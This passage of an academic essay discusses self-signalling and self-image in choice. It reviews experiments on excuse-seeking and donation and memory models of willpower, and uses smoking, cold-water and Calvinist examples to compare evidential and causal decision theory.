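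Self-image isn't the whole explanation either. Exley and Kessler (2023) ran a version in which the $6 or $5 went to a third person, so participants had no money of their own at stake. Many still didn't click. Comparing the two versions, they attribute only 19% to 34% of the avoidance to self-image. Some of the rest may come from inattention or confusion. Koppel and colleagues (2025) found that 22% of participants misunderstood important aspects of a simpler sharing game.

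Outside the laboratory, Adena and Huck (2020) studied people buying opera tickets online, who could add a donation for disadvantaged schoolchildren. Some customers could ignore the request, while others had to donate or tick a box that read either "No, thank you" or "I have donated already". Donations were higher in the second group. The opera house could see who had donated in either case, so Bénabou and Henkel attribute the difference to self-image. But having to respond may also have raised donations simply by making customers notice the request.

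People differ in how they respond to such excuses. *Actions and the Self* (2021) reports on a game in which one participant trusts another with money and the second can send some back. Of 117 people who sent money back, 41 sent less when it might not arrive, 55 sent the same amount, and 21 sent more. The study interprets sending less as self-deception and sending more as an attempt to maintain an identity. After a further choice that offered another excuse, it classifies 47 of the 117 as having exploited an excuse and 70 as having resisted to some extent.

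### Remembering the act and forgetting the motive

In *Willpower and personal rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004), people recall their past motives and feelings imperfectly, so they later draw conclusions about themselves from what they did. A donor can therefore learn about herself from a gift even if she knew how she felt when she gave it. This matters because models like these may seem to require her not to know, which is implausible, since a donor can usually tell whether she feels like giving.

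Someone who has given up smoking is tempted by a single cigarette. She knows how strong her craving is tonight, so she would learn nothing new by smoking. Next month she will have forgotten the craving but will remember whether she smoked. Suppose the cigarette is worth 3 units to her and staying off cigarettes for the year is worth 20. She puts her chance of succeeding at 0.7 if she remembers resisting and 0.5 if she remembers giving in. Smoking would make her less confident later, which lowers the expected value of trying to stay off cigarettes by 0.2 × 20 = 4 units. That is more than the cigarette is worth to her, so she should resist.

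EDT and CDT agree about this, because tonight's act causes next month's memory. The tickle defence doesn't remove her reason to resist either, because even if she knows all her desires now, her later self won't, and her act will influence what that self believes.

On this theory, the precedent set by a single lapse can matter far more than the lapse's direct effects. People may therefore adopt personal rules and follow them too rigidly, which Bénabou and Tirole offer as an explanation of miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. They also find that earlier external constraints reduce self-control. If somebody else locks a smoker's cigarettes away, not smoking is no evidence of her willpower, so she gains no confidence from it.

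Bénabou and Henkel report some evidence that people lose track of what they once wanted. Müller and colleagues (2022) studied people who had said ten years earlier how many children they wanted. Those who went on to have more were willing to pay not to be reminded of their answer. Other studies find that people remember their moral acts better than their selfish ones. So people may later misremember even their acts, which makes it easier to keep a good opinion of themselves without behaving well.

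### Wanting the fact or wanting the belief

How long a subject keeps her arm in the cold water doesn't show whether she wants a healthy heart or wants to believe that she has one. If she wants the belief, CDT can explain what she does, since enduring the cold helps to cause that belief. If she cares only about her heart, and endures the cold because endurance is a sign that it is healthy, she is choosing as an EDT agent would.

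An experimenter could try to separate the desire for relief from EDT reasoning by promising an accurate diagnosis straight after the test. False relief would then last only a few minutes, so a subject who wanted relief would have little reason to endure the pain, while an EDT agent would have as much reason as before. Experiments on intelligence tests come close to this. People often respond more to good news about their scores than to bad news, and Drobner (2022) found that they do so more when they don't expect ever to learn the truth. Coutts (2019) found no such bias among subjects who knew they would learn it. These results suggest that people value the belief for as long as they can keep it, but they concern how people interpret news, not which acts they choose.

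Even clear evidence that people choose acts as good signs would not show that they ought to. People also make systematic mistakes about probability, and those mistakes are no reason to revise the probability calculus. If the cold-water subjects were behaving foolishly, that would not count against EDT either. A subject who knows that she is holding out to get a good result also knows that her endurance is no longer evidence about her heart, so EDT gives her no reason to continue. EDT could recommend holding out only to a subject who didn't know her own motive.

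Experiments can supply information about preferences, which every decision theory takes as given. *A Response to Prelec* discusses a Calvinist who is tempted by one pleasurable sin. He believes that God has already decided whom to save, and that sinning would be a sign that he is not among them. He may abstain because sinning would leave him tormented by doubt for years. That torment would be a real effect of the sin, so CDT can recommend abstaining. He may instead abstain because he wants to be saved and the saved would resist. CDT then implies that he is giving up a pleasure for nothing, while EDT may recommend abstaining. A psychologist might be able to find out which motive he has, but if it is the second, she would still need an argument about decision theory to say whether he is making a mistake.
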